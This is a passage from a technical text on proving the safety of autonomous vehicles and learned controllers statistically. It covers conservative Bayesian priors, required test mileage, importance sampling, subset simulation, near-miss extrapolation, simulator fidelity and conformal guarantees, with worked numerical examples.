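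An assessor of landing controllers faces the same gap. Strong crosswinds occur on one day in 20, and the controller fails in all of them. On a calm day its risk is below 5%, so the evidence grows at every landing. If the testers make ten landings a day and every day is calm, the evidence passes 20 on the eighth day. The chance of eight days without a strong crosswind is 66%. The assessor can close this gap by placing one bet per day instead of one per landing, and counting any day with a failure as a loss. Approval would then take 73 days without a failure.

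## Using evidence from outside the test programme

By the time a car starts its approval miles, its engineers usually know things about it that those miles won't show. They may have proved that the emergency-stop code has no faults, or watched earlier systems built the same way run for years without trouble. A success-run calculation doesn't use this evidence. A Bayesian assessor can include it in the prior, but must then justify that choice of prior.

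### How a convenient prior decides the result

A complete prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. An assessor might be able to argue from similar projects that a system has an 80% chance of failing less than once in 1,000 demands, but could not say how that 80% is spread between zero and one in 1,000. So they pick a convenient curve, which adds beliefs they don't hold. Zhao and colleagues warned in their 2020 study of autonomous vehicles that these extra beliefs can determine the result when a test produces few or no failures.

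Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the choice of prior matters. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of the failure probability: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Of all the priors that share these three probabilities, the least favourable requires 46,861 demands. The uniform prior requires about a tenth as many only because of its shape within each range, and no evidence supported that shape.

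### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require inventing a shape for the prior distribution. Bishop and colleagues introduced the method, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

In Zhao and colleagues' method, the assessor states only two beliefs about a car's death rate per mile. The first is a probability θ that the rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The second is that the rate can't be below some tiny floor, because a tyre or engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, so the assessor finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence that the rate is below the claimed limit p, and reports that confidence.

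Suppose the car has driven n miles without a death. This record supports the claim only so far as good cars are more likely than bad ones to produce it, and the least favourable prior makes that difference as small as possible. All of θ goes exactly at ε, because a car that barely meets the goal is the good car least likely to stay clean. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p, because a car that narrowly misses the limit is the bad car most likely to stay clean. Nothing goes between ε and p, where a car would satisfy the claim. The result is a prior with only two points, and the posterior confidence is

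θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Nobody has to believe this prior. Its use is that no other prior consistent with the two beliefs can give a lower confidence.

### 69 million miles or 476 million

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to RAND's question of how far a car must drive without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The limit p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the goal ε is 100 times lower, and θ is 0.9.

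The calculation is easiest in odds. A θ of 0.9 means starting odds of 9:1 that the car is good, and 95% confidence means odds of 19:1. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), which is approximately e^(p − ε). The distance needed is therefore ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles. If θ is 0.1, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes about 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues give these two results, and the other rows below follow from the same formula.

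| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Starting odds | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 144 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 0 |

RAND's figure of 275 million miles, calculated without a prior belief, is almost the same as the distance needed by an assessor who starts out 50% sure that the car meets the goal. The last row is more worrying, because an assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no road test.

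The required test distance depends much less on how ambitious the goal is than on θ, the assessor's prior confidence that the car meets it. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the car is ten times safer than human drivers, the distance rises from 69 million to 76 million miles. If the assessor is 90% sure only that it is twice as safe, the distance is 137 million miles. A developer who wants to show parity with human drivers should therefore state the most modest goal that still reduces the distance, since 90% confidence in it is far easier to defend.

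A modest goal limits later claims. No amount of failure-free driving can support a limit stricter than the goal ε, because the least favourable prior can place every car that meets the goal exactly at ε, where it fails the stricter claim. With θ at 0.9, conservative Bayesian inference also requires more miles than the RAND method for limits up to about a third looser than ε.

### What a death costs

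Suppose the car drives 69 million miles and then kills someone. The company attributes the death to bad luck, changes nothing and asks to keep driving until confidence in the car's safety returns to 95%.

After the death, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at the floor instead of the goal, because a car at the floor would almost never have caused this death. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A car at the human rate is 10.9 million times as likely to have a death on any given mile, so one death cuts the odds that the car is at the floor by that factor. Making up for this adds ln(10.9 million), or 16.2, to the earlier 0.747. The total distance becomes 1.56 billion miles, almost 1.5 billion more than without the death. RAND's fleet of 100 cars would drive the first 69 million miles in about three years and the rest in another 68.

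The number of clean miles needed to make up for a death depends mostly on the floor. If the assessor could defend a floor of one death per 100 billion miles, it would be about 640 million. There is a good argument for a higher floor, because other drivers will sometimes hit even a perfect car. For parts of a car, there is also data to support a floor. In their work on safety monitors, Salako and Muhammad (2026) cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which errors persisted. With no floor, the good cars might be perfect, and no number of clean miles after a death would restore any confidence.

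Zhao and colleagues also calculated distances for one death and for 43, each with a claim stricter than the human rate:

| Method | 1 death, limit of 0.41 per 100 million miles | 43 deaths, limit of 0.87 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 243 million miles | 5 billion |
| Jeffreys' prior | 948 million | 6.3 billion |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 0.9 | 3.9 billion | 79 billion |

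The classical figures match RAND's formula for showing that a car beats the human rate of 1.09, which is easier than showing that its rate is below 0.41 or 0.87. The uniform prior is a fairer comparison. The conservative method needs about three times as much distance as the uniform prior after one death and 12 times as much after 43.

The figure of 79 billion miles is hard to accept as an assessment of the car. With 43 deaths in 6.4 billion miles, the car's death rate is well measured at about 60 times the engineering goal, so a sensible assessor would no longer believe that the car probably met the goal. The observed rate lies between the goal and the limit, where the least favourable prior puts no probability. Zhao and colleagues note that an assessor with evidence for a further belief can add it, which makes the result less pessimistic. An assessor who expects deaths should state beliefs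 about rates between the goal and the limit before testing starts.

In practice the company may redesign the car after a death. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), who first published the 69 and 476 million figures, warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a redesign could make the earlier data obsolete.

### What can support 90% confidence

The most promising source is a simple backup around the learned controller, such as a monitor that watches for imminent collisions and brings the car to a safe stop. If the monitor has no learned parts, engineers can write down its requirements and verify it by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues would then set θ to the fraction of similar past systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults.

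Whether such a monitor is possible depends on the task. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) asks whether engineers can find a region of behaviour that is safe, useful and easier to assure than the learned system. They also need to detect when the car leaves that region and to recover. Keeping a safe distance from a solid obstacle may meet these conditions, but recognising a pedestrian in a camera image does not, since *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) counts this among the tasks that only machine learning can do. A network's confidence score is a poor substitute for a monitor, because networks can be wrong with high confidence. In a 2021 talk, Strigini said that simple monitors may be "perfect", meaning that they never systematically miss a danger. He added that the reasoning behind a claim of perfection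 may contain mistakes, and that perfection becomes less likely as the environment gets more complex.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call it illusory to test a controller and its monitor separately and multiply the results, because the share of dangerous situations that the monitor catches depends on which ones the controller creates. Suppose the controller creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 miles and the monitor prevents 99% of the resulting crashes, so the car crashes once in a million miles. Further training then halves the dangerous situations to one in 20,000 miles, but mostly removes those the monitor handled easily, so the monitor now prevents only 97% of the crashes. The car then crashes once in about 670,000 miles, more often than before.

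Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a driving simulator, where a neural network drove the car and a monitor used laser range-finding to detect obstacles. They saved the network at several stages of training, recorded each trip without the monitor, then replayed it with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before the crash. Further training could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the network safer by itself while making the whole car less safe. The car was primitive and its training stopped early, so this shows only that the effect can happen. But it means that a monitor's test score supports θ only for the controller it was tested with.

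Formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is strong evidence for the monitor but much weaker evidence for the network. Engineers can prove that a program always brakes below a certain distance. To prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, they would first have to define a pedestrian in pixels. Evidence about process, such as the team's skill and the thoroughness of its reviews, is weaker still, because a good process makes a good system more likely but doesn't show how good the system is.

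Even a good benchmark score is hard to relate to failures per demand, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes. For example, a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians in single images might miss far fewer over a vehicle's whole approach, or it might miss the same pedestrian in every image.

The record of similar systems is the most direct evidence, but showing that an earlier car met a goal for deaths takes too many miles as well. Showing at 95% confidence that it met a goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles would have taken more than 27 billion miles without a death, about 100 times Waymo's total. One predecessor would also be too few, because under a uniform prior an assessor would need eight comparable systems that all met the goal to be 90% sure that a ninth would. Testing in other conditions counts too, but for less. In an example from *Reusing Operational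 Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one operating domain replaced only about 120 in another.

The record is much more useful for more frequent events. Showing a rate of serious-injury crashes ten times below San Francisco's benchmark takes about 77 million miles without one, which a large fleet can drive. A θ of 0.9 is therefore plausible for an injury claim in a few years, but for deaths it has to rest almost entirely on verified backups.

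### Recording the doubts

An assessor who has spent months building the case for a system is likely to read this evidence generously. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way of writing safety cases to counter this bias. The people writing a case must search for reasons to doubt each part of it and record how they dealt with those doubts.

Bloomfield and Rushby first ask whether a piece of evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure takes the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, and divides the result by the sum of the two. A score near 0 means the evidence is worthless, and a score near 1 means it is strong. Take the claim that a landing controller fails once in 100 landings, against the alternative that it fails once in 20. Ten landings without a failure score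 0.20, and 59 score 0.84. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements to numbers, but just asking the question can expose weak evidence. In their example, engineers trust a program that judges test results because it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since, that record is no evidence that the program judges results correctly against the changed requirements.

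Bloomfield and Rushby call a reason for doubt a defeater. One of their examples starts with a report that a system passed N tests. A reviewer objects that this could hide failures along the way, so the claim becomes N consecutive failure-free demands and no other failures. Reviewers then ask whether the results were judged correctly, and whether the tested software is the software the company will release. Each doubt stays in the case until someone answers it or knowingly accepts it. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a separate team write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe, which needs only one strong defeater.

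Graydon and Holloway examined 12 elaborate formulas proposed for calculating confidence in a safety case and got implausible results from all of them. But if every step in the case is strictly logical and the supporting claims are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each claim. Twenty claims that are each 95% certain give an overall confidence of only 36%. To reach 90% overall, each of the twenty has to be about 99.5% certain.

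An assessor can then take recorded doubts into account when setting θ, although Bloomfield and Rushby do not work through this for a car. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a car meets its goal if the monitor's requirements are complete, but only 90% sure that they are complete. If the assessor gives no credit to the case where they are incomplete, θ falls to 0.81, and the required fatality-free distance roughly doubles, from 69 million to about 139 million miles.

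### Conservative about what?

A prior that is conservative for one question can be optimistic for another. Suppose the car has driven 100 million miles without a death and θ is still 0.9. The worst-case confidence that its death rate is below the human rate is 96.4%. The least favourable prior for the expected death rate is different, and puts the doubtful 10% at about 1.05 deaths per 100 million miles. Anyone who reused that prior for the first question would report 100% confidence, because it places even the doubtful 10% below the human rate of 1.09. Zhao and colleagues give examples of this mistake in both directions and conclude that each measure needs its own proof.

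Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, makes the more basic criticism that the method gives a car a single failure rate, although the risk varies with the road and weather. He models a separate rate for each operating condition and treats the share of miles in each as uncertain. In his constructed examples, conservative Bayesian predictions can be more optimistic than his. His model can even predict a higher risk after a crash-free test. This could happen if, for instance, an assessor expected 5% of miles to be difficult and 20% turned out to be. A short crash-free test hardly changes the assessor's estimate of the risk on difficult roads, but the assessor now expects the car to meet them more often.

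Salako and Muhammad (2026) reply that if the model had included Popov's operating conditions, its result would have been conservative for those conditions too. This is correct, but the assessor would then have to defend beliefs about every condition.

The remaining objection is that the whole calculation depends on θ, which is a judgement. Formal procedures can make the judgement easier to check. For example, experts might say how surprised they would be by different outcomes, such as a crash in the first month. American nuclear risk assessors have used formal elicitation of this kind where data were lacking. Salako and Muhammad say that these procedures don't uncover a correct value, and recommend repeating the calculation for every value that someone could reasonably defend.

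Defenders of the method reply that every Bayesian calculation depends on judgement, and that theirs requires less of it and states it openly. Salako and Muhammad (2025) argue that if the answer looks too pessimistic, the assessor's evidence was too weak to rule out the bad case. Zhao and colleagues add that a disappointing result shows engineers which evidence is missing while they can still change the design. Salako and Muhammad concede that for extremely strict requirements the stated beliefs will strongly influence the answer, and that more work is needed to identify when such beliefs are justified. Until then, an assessor who can defend any θ between 0.8 and 0.9 should plan for 144 million miles rather than 69 million.

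## Estimating rare failures with simulation

A simulator can run landings or trips day and night without endangering anyone, so engineers often use one when a failure probability is too small to measure in real operation. In plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, they draw conditions from the operational profile, run the controller and count the failures. If the true failure probability is μ, the relative error after n runs, meaning the typical error as a share of μ, is

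√((1 − μ) / (nμ))

When failures are rare, the relative standard error of a failure probability estimated from independent simulation runs is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. A 10% error therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million runs if the failure probability is one in a million. About 3 million runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a million, but this gives an upper limit instead of an estimate.

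Detailed simulators are often too slow to estimate rare failure rates directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, needed 936 hours on several cloud servers to simulate about 3,500 laps of a test town. At that speed, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years. Engineers can reduce the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common and correcting the estimate for that change, approaching failure in stages, or extrapolating from near misses.

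### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality and give each run a weight that undoes the change. If P(x) is the probability of conditions x in real operation and q(x) is their probability in the simulator, the estimate from n runs is

(1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed

Suppose a landing controller fails only in violent gusts. One landing in 10,000 meets such a gust, and the controller fails in one of every 100 gusts, so its failure probability is one in a million. Engineers simulate a gust in half of their landings, which gives each gust landing a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 include a gust, and about 100 of those fail. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 5,000 times as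 many runs for the same error.

Giving each run its own weight is a finer version of weighting scenarios by how often they occur. In simulated traffic, a run's weight is the product of one factor for each choice a simulated driver makes, and it can grow very large. Suppose the simulator gives a driver an even chance of making a dangerous manoeuvre that real drivers almost never make. Each time the driver behaves normally instead, the run's weight doubles, and after 20 such moments it is about a million. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* limits this growth by changing the behaviour of only the most dangerous nearby vehicle at each critical moment.

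Importance sampling gives the right answer on average if the simulator can produce every condition in which the controller might fail. A single study may still be far off if those conditions are much rarer in the simulator than in reality. The estimate is suspect if a few runs supply most of it, if one more failure raises it sharply, or if the weights of all runs, including safe ones, don't average about 1.

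### When the search misses a larger weakness

The same controller might have another weakness the engineers don't know about. Suppose that in calm air, a rare altimeter error makes it land too hard once in 100,000 landings. Its total failure probability is then 11 in a million. The 10,000 simulated landings without a gust will contain only 0.1 of these failures on average, and each of those landings has a weight of about 2.

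| Calm-air failures in the 20,000 runs | Chance | Reported failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 9% | 101 in a million |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 201 in a million or more |

The average over many such studies is correct, at 11 in a million. But nine studies in ten would give an estimate of one in a million, which is eleven times too low, and report an error of only 10%. The usual checks wouldn't reveal the problem, because the weights average 1, about 100 failures contribute equally, and another 20,000 runs would probably give the same answer. In most of the remaining studies, a single run supplies 99% of the estimate, and an engineer might discard that run as an outlier.

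The 20,000 runs measure only the risk from gusts to within about 10%. For calm air, 10,000 landings without a failure show at 95% confidence only that the controller fails less than about once in 3,300 landings. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million calm landings without a failure, as many as a success run. Importance sampling saves runs only for failure conditions that the engineers or their search algorithm have already identified.

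Automatic searches can also miss failure regions. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-dimensional example with two separate failure regions to test an algorithm that moves its sampling step by step towards failures. When the algorithm could centre its sampling on only one point, it underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, although its estimated error was below 5%. With two centres, it did well. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) shows that missing a region does little harm if it is far less probable than the one the search found, but an engineer who has missed a region doesn't know how probable it is.

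Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound. They train a neural network to enclose all conditions that might cause a failure, assuming that if one condition causes a failure, every more extreme one does too. They tested this on a simulated car following another that changed its acceleration at random every four seconds. Plain simulation found no crash in 10,000 runs, while their method gave upper and lower bounds on the crash probability. The assumption is reasonable for a car ahead that brakes harder and harder, but much less plausible for a network that misreads one particular combination of sensor values, for the same reason that Littlewood and Strigini doubted stress tests of software.

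*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds guarantees that hold for a finite number of runs. Any such guarantee has to allow for failures that the runs missed. In the gust example, observing one such failure in calm air would have added 100 in a million to the estimate.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, estimates the probability of failure in stages. Engineers choose a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, such as vertical speed at touchdown. They might simulate 1,000 landings, keep the 100 with the fastest touchdowns, and slightly vary the conditions of those 100 to produce new landings. They accept only new landings that touch down at least as fast as the slowest of the 100. They then keep the fastest tenth of the new set and repeat the process until they reach speeds that count as failures.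 The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage.

*SCARCE* (2026) gives one in ten as the typical share of runs that advance to the next stage, so estimating a probability of one in a million takes six stages. If all runs were independent, about 5,400 per stage, or 32,000 in total, would give a 10% error. Engineers need more because each new run is a modified copy of an earlier one.

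The score must rise gradually as failure approaches, and the modified copies must be able to reach every region where the controller fails. A learned controller can break the first condition by landing gently except at one particular sensor reading, so that no stage leads towards the crash. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, explain that the second condition can fail when there are several failure regions, because the copies can get trapped near one of them. In Arief and colleagues' two-region example, splitting underestimated the failure probability by 30% to 40%. Engineers can check for this by repeating the whole procedure from new starting runs. The estimate is unreliable if the results differ by more than the reported error, or if all the final failures descend from a handful of starting runs.

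*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling around several centres. The method gave accurate results in numerical examples with probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000, which are far higher than the probability of a fatal crash in a mile of driving. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), engineers who test driving systems already use splitting, and they see the large number of variables needed to describe a scenario as the main limitation.

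### Extrapolating from near misses

Real driving produces many near misses for every crash. Engineers can use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to estimate how often collisions would happen. They often measure closeness by time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

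Suppose 1,000 in every million trips include a moment with less than one second to collision, 500 include one with less than 0.9 seconds, and the number keeps halving with each further tenth of a second. Ten halvings reach zero seconds, so the trend predicts about one collision per million trips. A small error in the rate of decline changes this prediction a lot. If the number fell by 40% with each tenth instead of 50%, the prediction would be about six collisions per million trips, and if it fell by 60%, about one per 10 million.

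Engineers can check the curve by fitting it to the milder near misses and predicting the severe ones. In this example, the curve predicts that about 31 trips in a million will have less than half a second to spare, so a count of 60 would mean the curve is wrong. Engineers should also distrust a prediction that changes when they move the threshold for what counts as a near miss.

The extrapolation works only if collisions arise in the same way as the near misses. A car that tends to brake late will have near misses that help predict its crashes. If it also fails to see certain pedestrians, it won't brake for them at all, and a curve fitted to late braking won't predict those crashes. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that the data also leave out dangerous states that never became conflicts. For example, a car may speed up towards the car ahead and avoid a near miss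 only because that car didn't brake.

This method can use real driving data, without a simulator. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues (2025) fitted such curves to time-to-collision data from autonomous vehicles' sensors on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They estimated the short-term crash risk on those roads, but approving a controller would require the same analysis for miles driven by one frozen version of it.

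### Testing cars in hostile traffic

In the best-known demonstration of importance sampling for cars, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a simulated vehicle near the test car should make a dangerous manoeuvre. Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed in a related task because crashes were too rare to learn from. They therefore trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in the related task.

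In Feng and colleagues' basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Plain simulation would need about 190 million drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, but their method needed an average of 91,000. The car crashed in about one in 300 drives in the hostile traffic, compared with one in 6 million in normal traffic, and their method weighted the results to correct for the difference. They checked the corrected rate against 234 million ordinary drives. At that rate, those drives would include only about 37 crashes, so the check can't detect an error much smaller than a third.

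One of their training methods let the network control the traffic it learned from. The number of crashes rose steadily and the training seemed to be working, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule. They then tested a real car on two tracks, adding virtual vehicles to its surroundings, and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. Checking those results with ordinary testing would take 20 million or more tests, which nobody could run.

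Liu and colleagues, from the same research group, have since tested a newer version of the same open-source driving software in a simulated town. They estimated about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A rate this high is easy to estimate, since plain simulation would measure it to within 10% in about 33,000 miles. The test was more useful for finding faults. In one roundabout, the car got stuck whenever another vehicle entered in a particular position, and the software's developers fixed the problem.

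*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) extends this kind of search to a commercial autonomous truck. Two learned sampling methods found failures where plain simulation had found none. Finding failures is easier than estimating their probability, because a search that misses half the failure regions can still find useful faults in the rest.

Some researchers choose test cases from recorded driving instead. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* describes a 2026 study that started with about 300,000 randomly selected segments of human driving, covering some 31,000 miles. The researchers weighted safety-critical events differently from routine driving and reduced the segments to a small set of representative cases. At a typical rate of three crashes per million miles, 31,000 ordinary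 miles would probably contain no crash, so such a set depends heavily on how well the recorded near misses represent crashes.

### Sampling where the decision is in doubt

An approval doesn't need a precise failure probability, so *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) concentrates simulations where the decision is most uncertain. It studies learned controllers, for a paper mill and a chemical plant, that should fail in no more than 5% of operating scenarios.

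The method starts with 50 simulated runs under different levels of disturbance, such as sensor noise and delay. It fits a statistical model that predicts a safety score for every other condition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then simulates the condition with the best combination of a predicted score close to the failure threshold, high uncertainty and a high probability of occurring in service. A second model estimates the controller's risk from these results. After adding a safety margin by conformal calibration, the method approves the controller, rejects it, or abstains and leaves a conventional controller in charge.

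About 4.4% of the controllers the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method in the main comparison. It reached a firm decision on 88.6% of controllers and used 152 simulated runs per search, against 280 to 320 for two competitors. The improvement was smaller over the closest competitor, which also samples near the failure threshold. That competitor needed 185 runs and approved unsafe controllers 7.2% of the time when both methods decided on 85% of cases.

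The 152 runs also don't include calibration. Jang and colleagues used 500 other controllers for it and recommend checking each on at least 500 fresh scenarios, or 250,000 runs in total. A developer who approves many similar controllers can spread those runs across them, but someone with a single car or aircraft can't. A limit of 5% is also far looser than one in a million, and near the stricter limit almost every region of the design domain would need far more samples.

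Jang and colleagues say their guarantee depends on the simulator and the mix of conditions they assumed. When 30% of that mix was wrong, false approvals rose to 19.4%. Recalibrating the method as new data arrived lowered the rate to 9.2%.

### The simulator's own error

More runs give a more precise estimate of the failure probability in the simulator, which can differ from that of the car or aircraft in the real world. Liu and colleagues, for example, gave the driving software the exact positions of all nearby objects instead of camera images, so their estimate excludes crashes caused by failing to recognise an object, a central risk for learned systems.

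The researchers compared their simulated traffic with real traffic. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan crashed 3.00 times. The rates agree partly because the researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes until their crashes matched real statistics. The comparison also covers only crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

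Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether a simulator is good enough, which they call risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if its estimated failure probability and the estimate from real tests differ by less than a chosen tolerance, at a chosen confidence level. They divide this difference into the simulator's bias, the sampling error of the real runs and the sampling error of the simulated runs, and more simulation reduces only the last.

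In one worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The two rates must agree within two percentage points at 95% confidence. The confidence is 83%, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91%. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and passes. They then simulate 50,000 scenarios and estimate a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

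That narrow range applies to the simulator. Widening it by the permitted two percentage points either way gives about 0.7% to 5.0% for real driving, while the 500 real scenarios alone give about 1.8% to 5.0%. So the 50,000 simulations have not yet improved the claim about real driving. Zhao and colleagues present the example as a demonstration and leave a proper method of combining the two kinds of evidence to future work. Engineers who adjust a simulator until it matches 500 real scenarios should also check it against new ones, as they would a controller.

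When failures are rare, agreement between simulated and real results is even weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate. A simulator in which the car never crashes would match 500 real trips without a crash. Zhao and colleagues add that a simulator can give the right failure rate but produce different failures from those on the road, and that missing a real hazard is worse than simulating one that never occurs.

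### Pairing real and simulated runs

Engineers can learn more from each real run if they recreate it in the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) estimates real performance by averaging many simulated runs, then adding the average difference between the paired results (real minus simulated).

Suppose a landing controller fails in 8 of 200 real landings. A simulation of the same landings reproduces five of those failures, misses three and adds one that did not happen, so the real failure rate is 2/200, or one percentage point, higher than the simulated rate. If another 10,000 simulated landings give a failure rate of 2.6%, the corrected estimate is 3.6%, with a standard error of about one point. Getting the same precision from real landings alone would take about 376 of them. But if all six simulated failures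 had occurred in landings that were safe in reality, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, worse than the 1.4 points from the 200 real landings alone.

In tests of robot arms, Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials, though in one case the gap between simulator and reality was too large for simulation to help. *Sim2Val* (2025) learns to predict real driving measurements from simulated ones, then applies a related correction, which also requires the real and simulated measurements to be correlated. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) notes that Badithela and colleagues' method works best with a simulator whose error is nearly constant, because a constant error is easy to subtract. The alternative is to assume a maximum gap between simulator and reality in advance, which gives a false result if the assumption is too optimistic and a weak one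 if it is too cautious.

One can also bound the simulator's error at each step of a run. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound, for every state and command, on the gap between the real system's next state and the simulator's average prediction. The bound holds with a stated probability and depends on how sharply the gap can change between measured points. If the bounds for six quantities, such as altitude and pitch, each hold with 99% probability, all six hold together with at least 94% probability.

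The number of real runs limits how low a failure rate we can claim from simulation. Suppose 2,000 real landings and their simulated copies all end safely. At 95% confidence, the real controller could still fail in up to about one in 670 landings that the simulator shows as safe. This limit holds even if the simulator estimates a failure rate of one in a million. A lower limit requires other evidence that the simulator is accurate, such as the quality of its physical models.

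Real tests can support a stricter claim if engineers concentrate them on dangerous conditions, as in importance sampling. If the controller landed safely in all 300 tests in violent gusts, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in less than 1% of them. Since only one landing in 10,000 meets such a gust, failures in such gusts would then occur in fewer than one landing in a million. Showing that failures in calm air are equally rare, without relying on the simulator, would still take 3 million real landings.

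## Statistical guarantees for learned controllers from sampled runs

Papers on control and machine learning often attach a guarantee to a learned controller instead of reporting a success run. A typical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the controller will violate its safety limits in at most 3% of new runs. The 3% refers to future runs of this controller, while the 95% is frequentist confidence, which allows for the chance that the runs already collected were unrepresentative. Some papers give a single probability averaged over both the collected and future runs, which is a weaker guarantee but easy to mistake for the two-part one.

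### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the scores of past runs to set a threshold for the next one. Engineers freeze the controller, run it n times and give each run a score that rises as the run gets worse, such as the vertical speed at touchdown. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next run will exceed that score with probability at most ε.

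With 99 runs and an ε of 1%, the threshold is the score at position 0.99 × 100 = 99 in the list sorted from best to worst, which is the worst score seen. If these runs and the next one all come from the same conditions, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the worst, so the new run has a 1 in 100 chance of being the worst. The argument needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the runs would not change any probability. With fewer than 99 runs, the position is past the end of the list, so the method cannot give a threshold for 1%. In general, it needs at least 1/ε − 1 runs.

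### Why 99 runs don't show 1%

That 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. A set that happens to include a terrible run gives a high threshold that new runs will rarely exceed, while a set of mild runs gives a low one that they will exceed more often. The engineers have only one set and can't tell which kind it is.

Consider the score that 3% of all runs would exceed. The engineers' threshold, the worst score in their 99 runs, falls below it only if all 99 runs do, which has a probability of 0.97⁹⁹, or 4.9%. So they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of new runs will exceed the threshold. For n runs and a share ε, this probability is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, gives the success-run formula with a reliability of 1 − ε.

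| Calibration runs | Chance that the next run exceeds the worst score, averaged over sets | Limit for the set in hand, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |

Supporting 1% for the set in hand takes 299 runs, the same as a success run.

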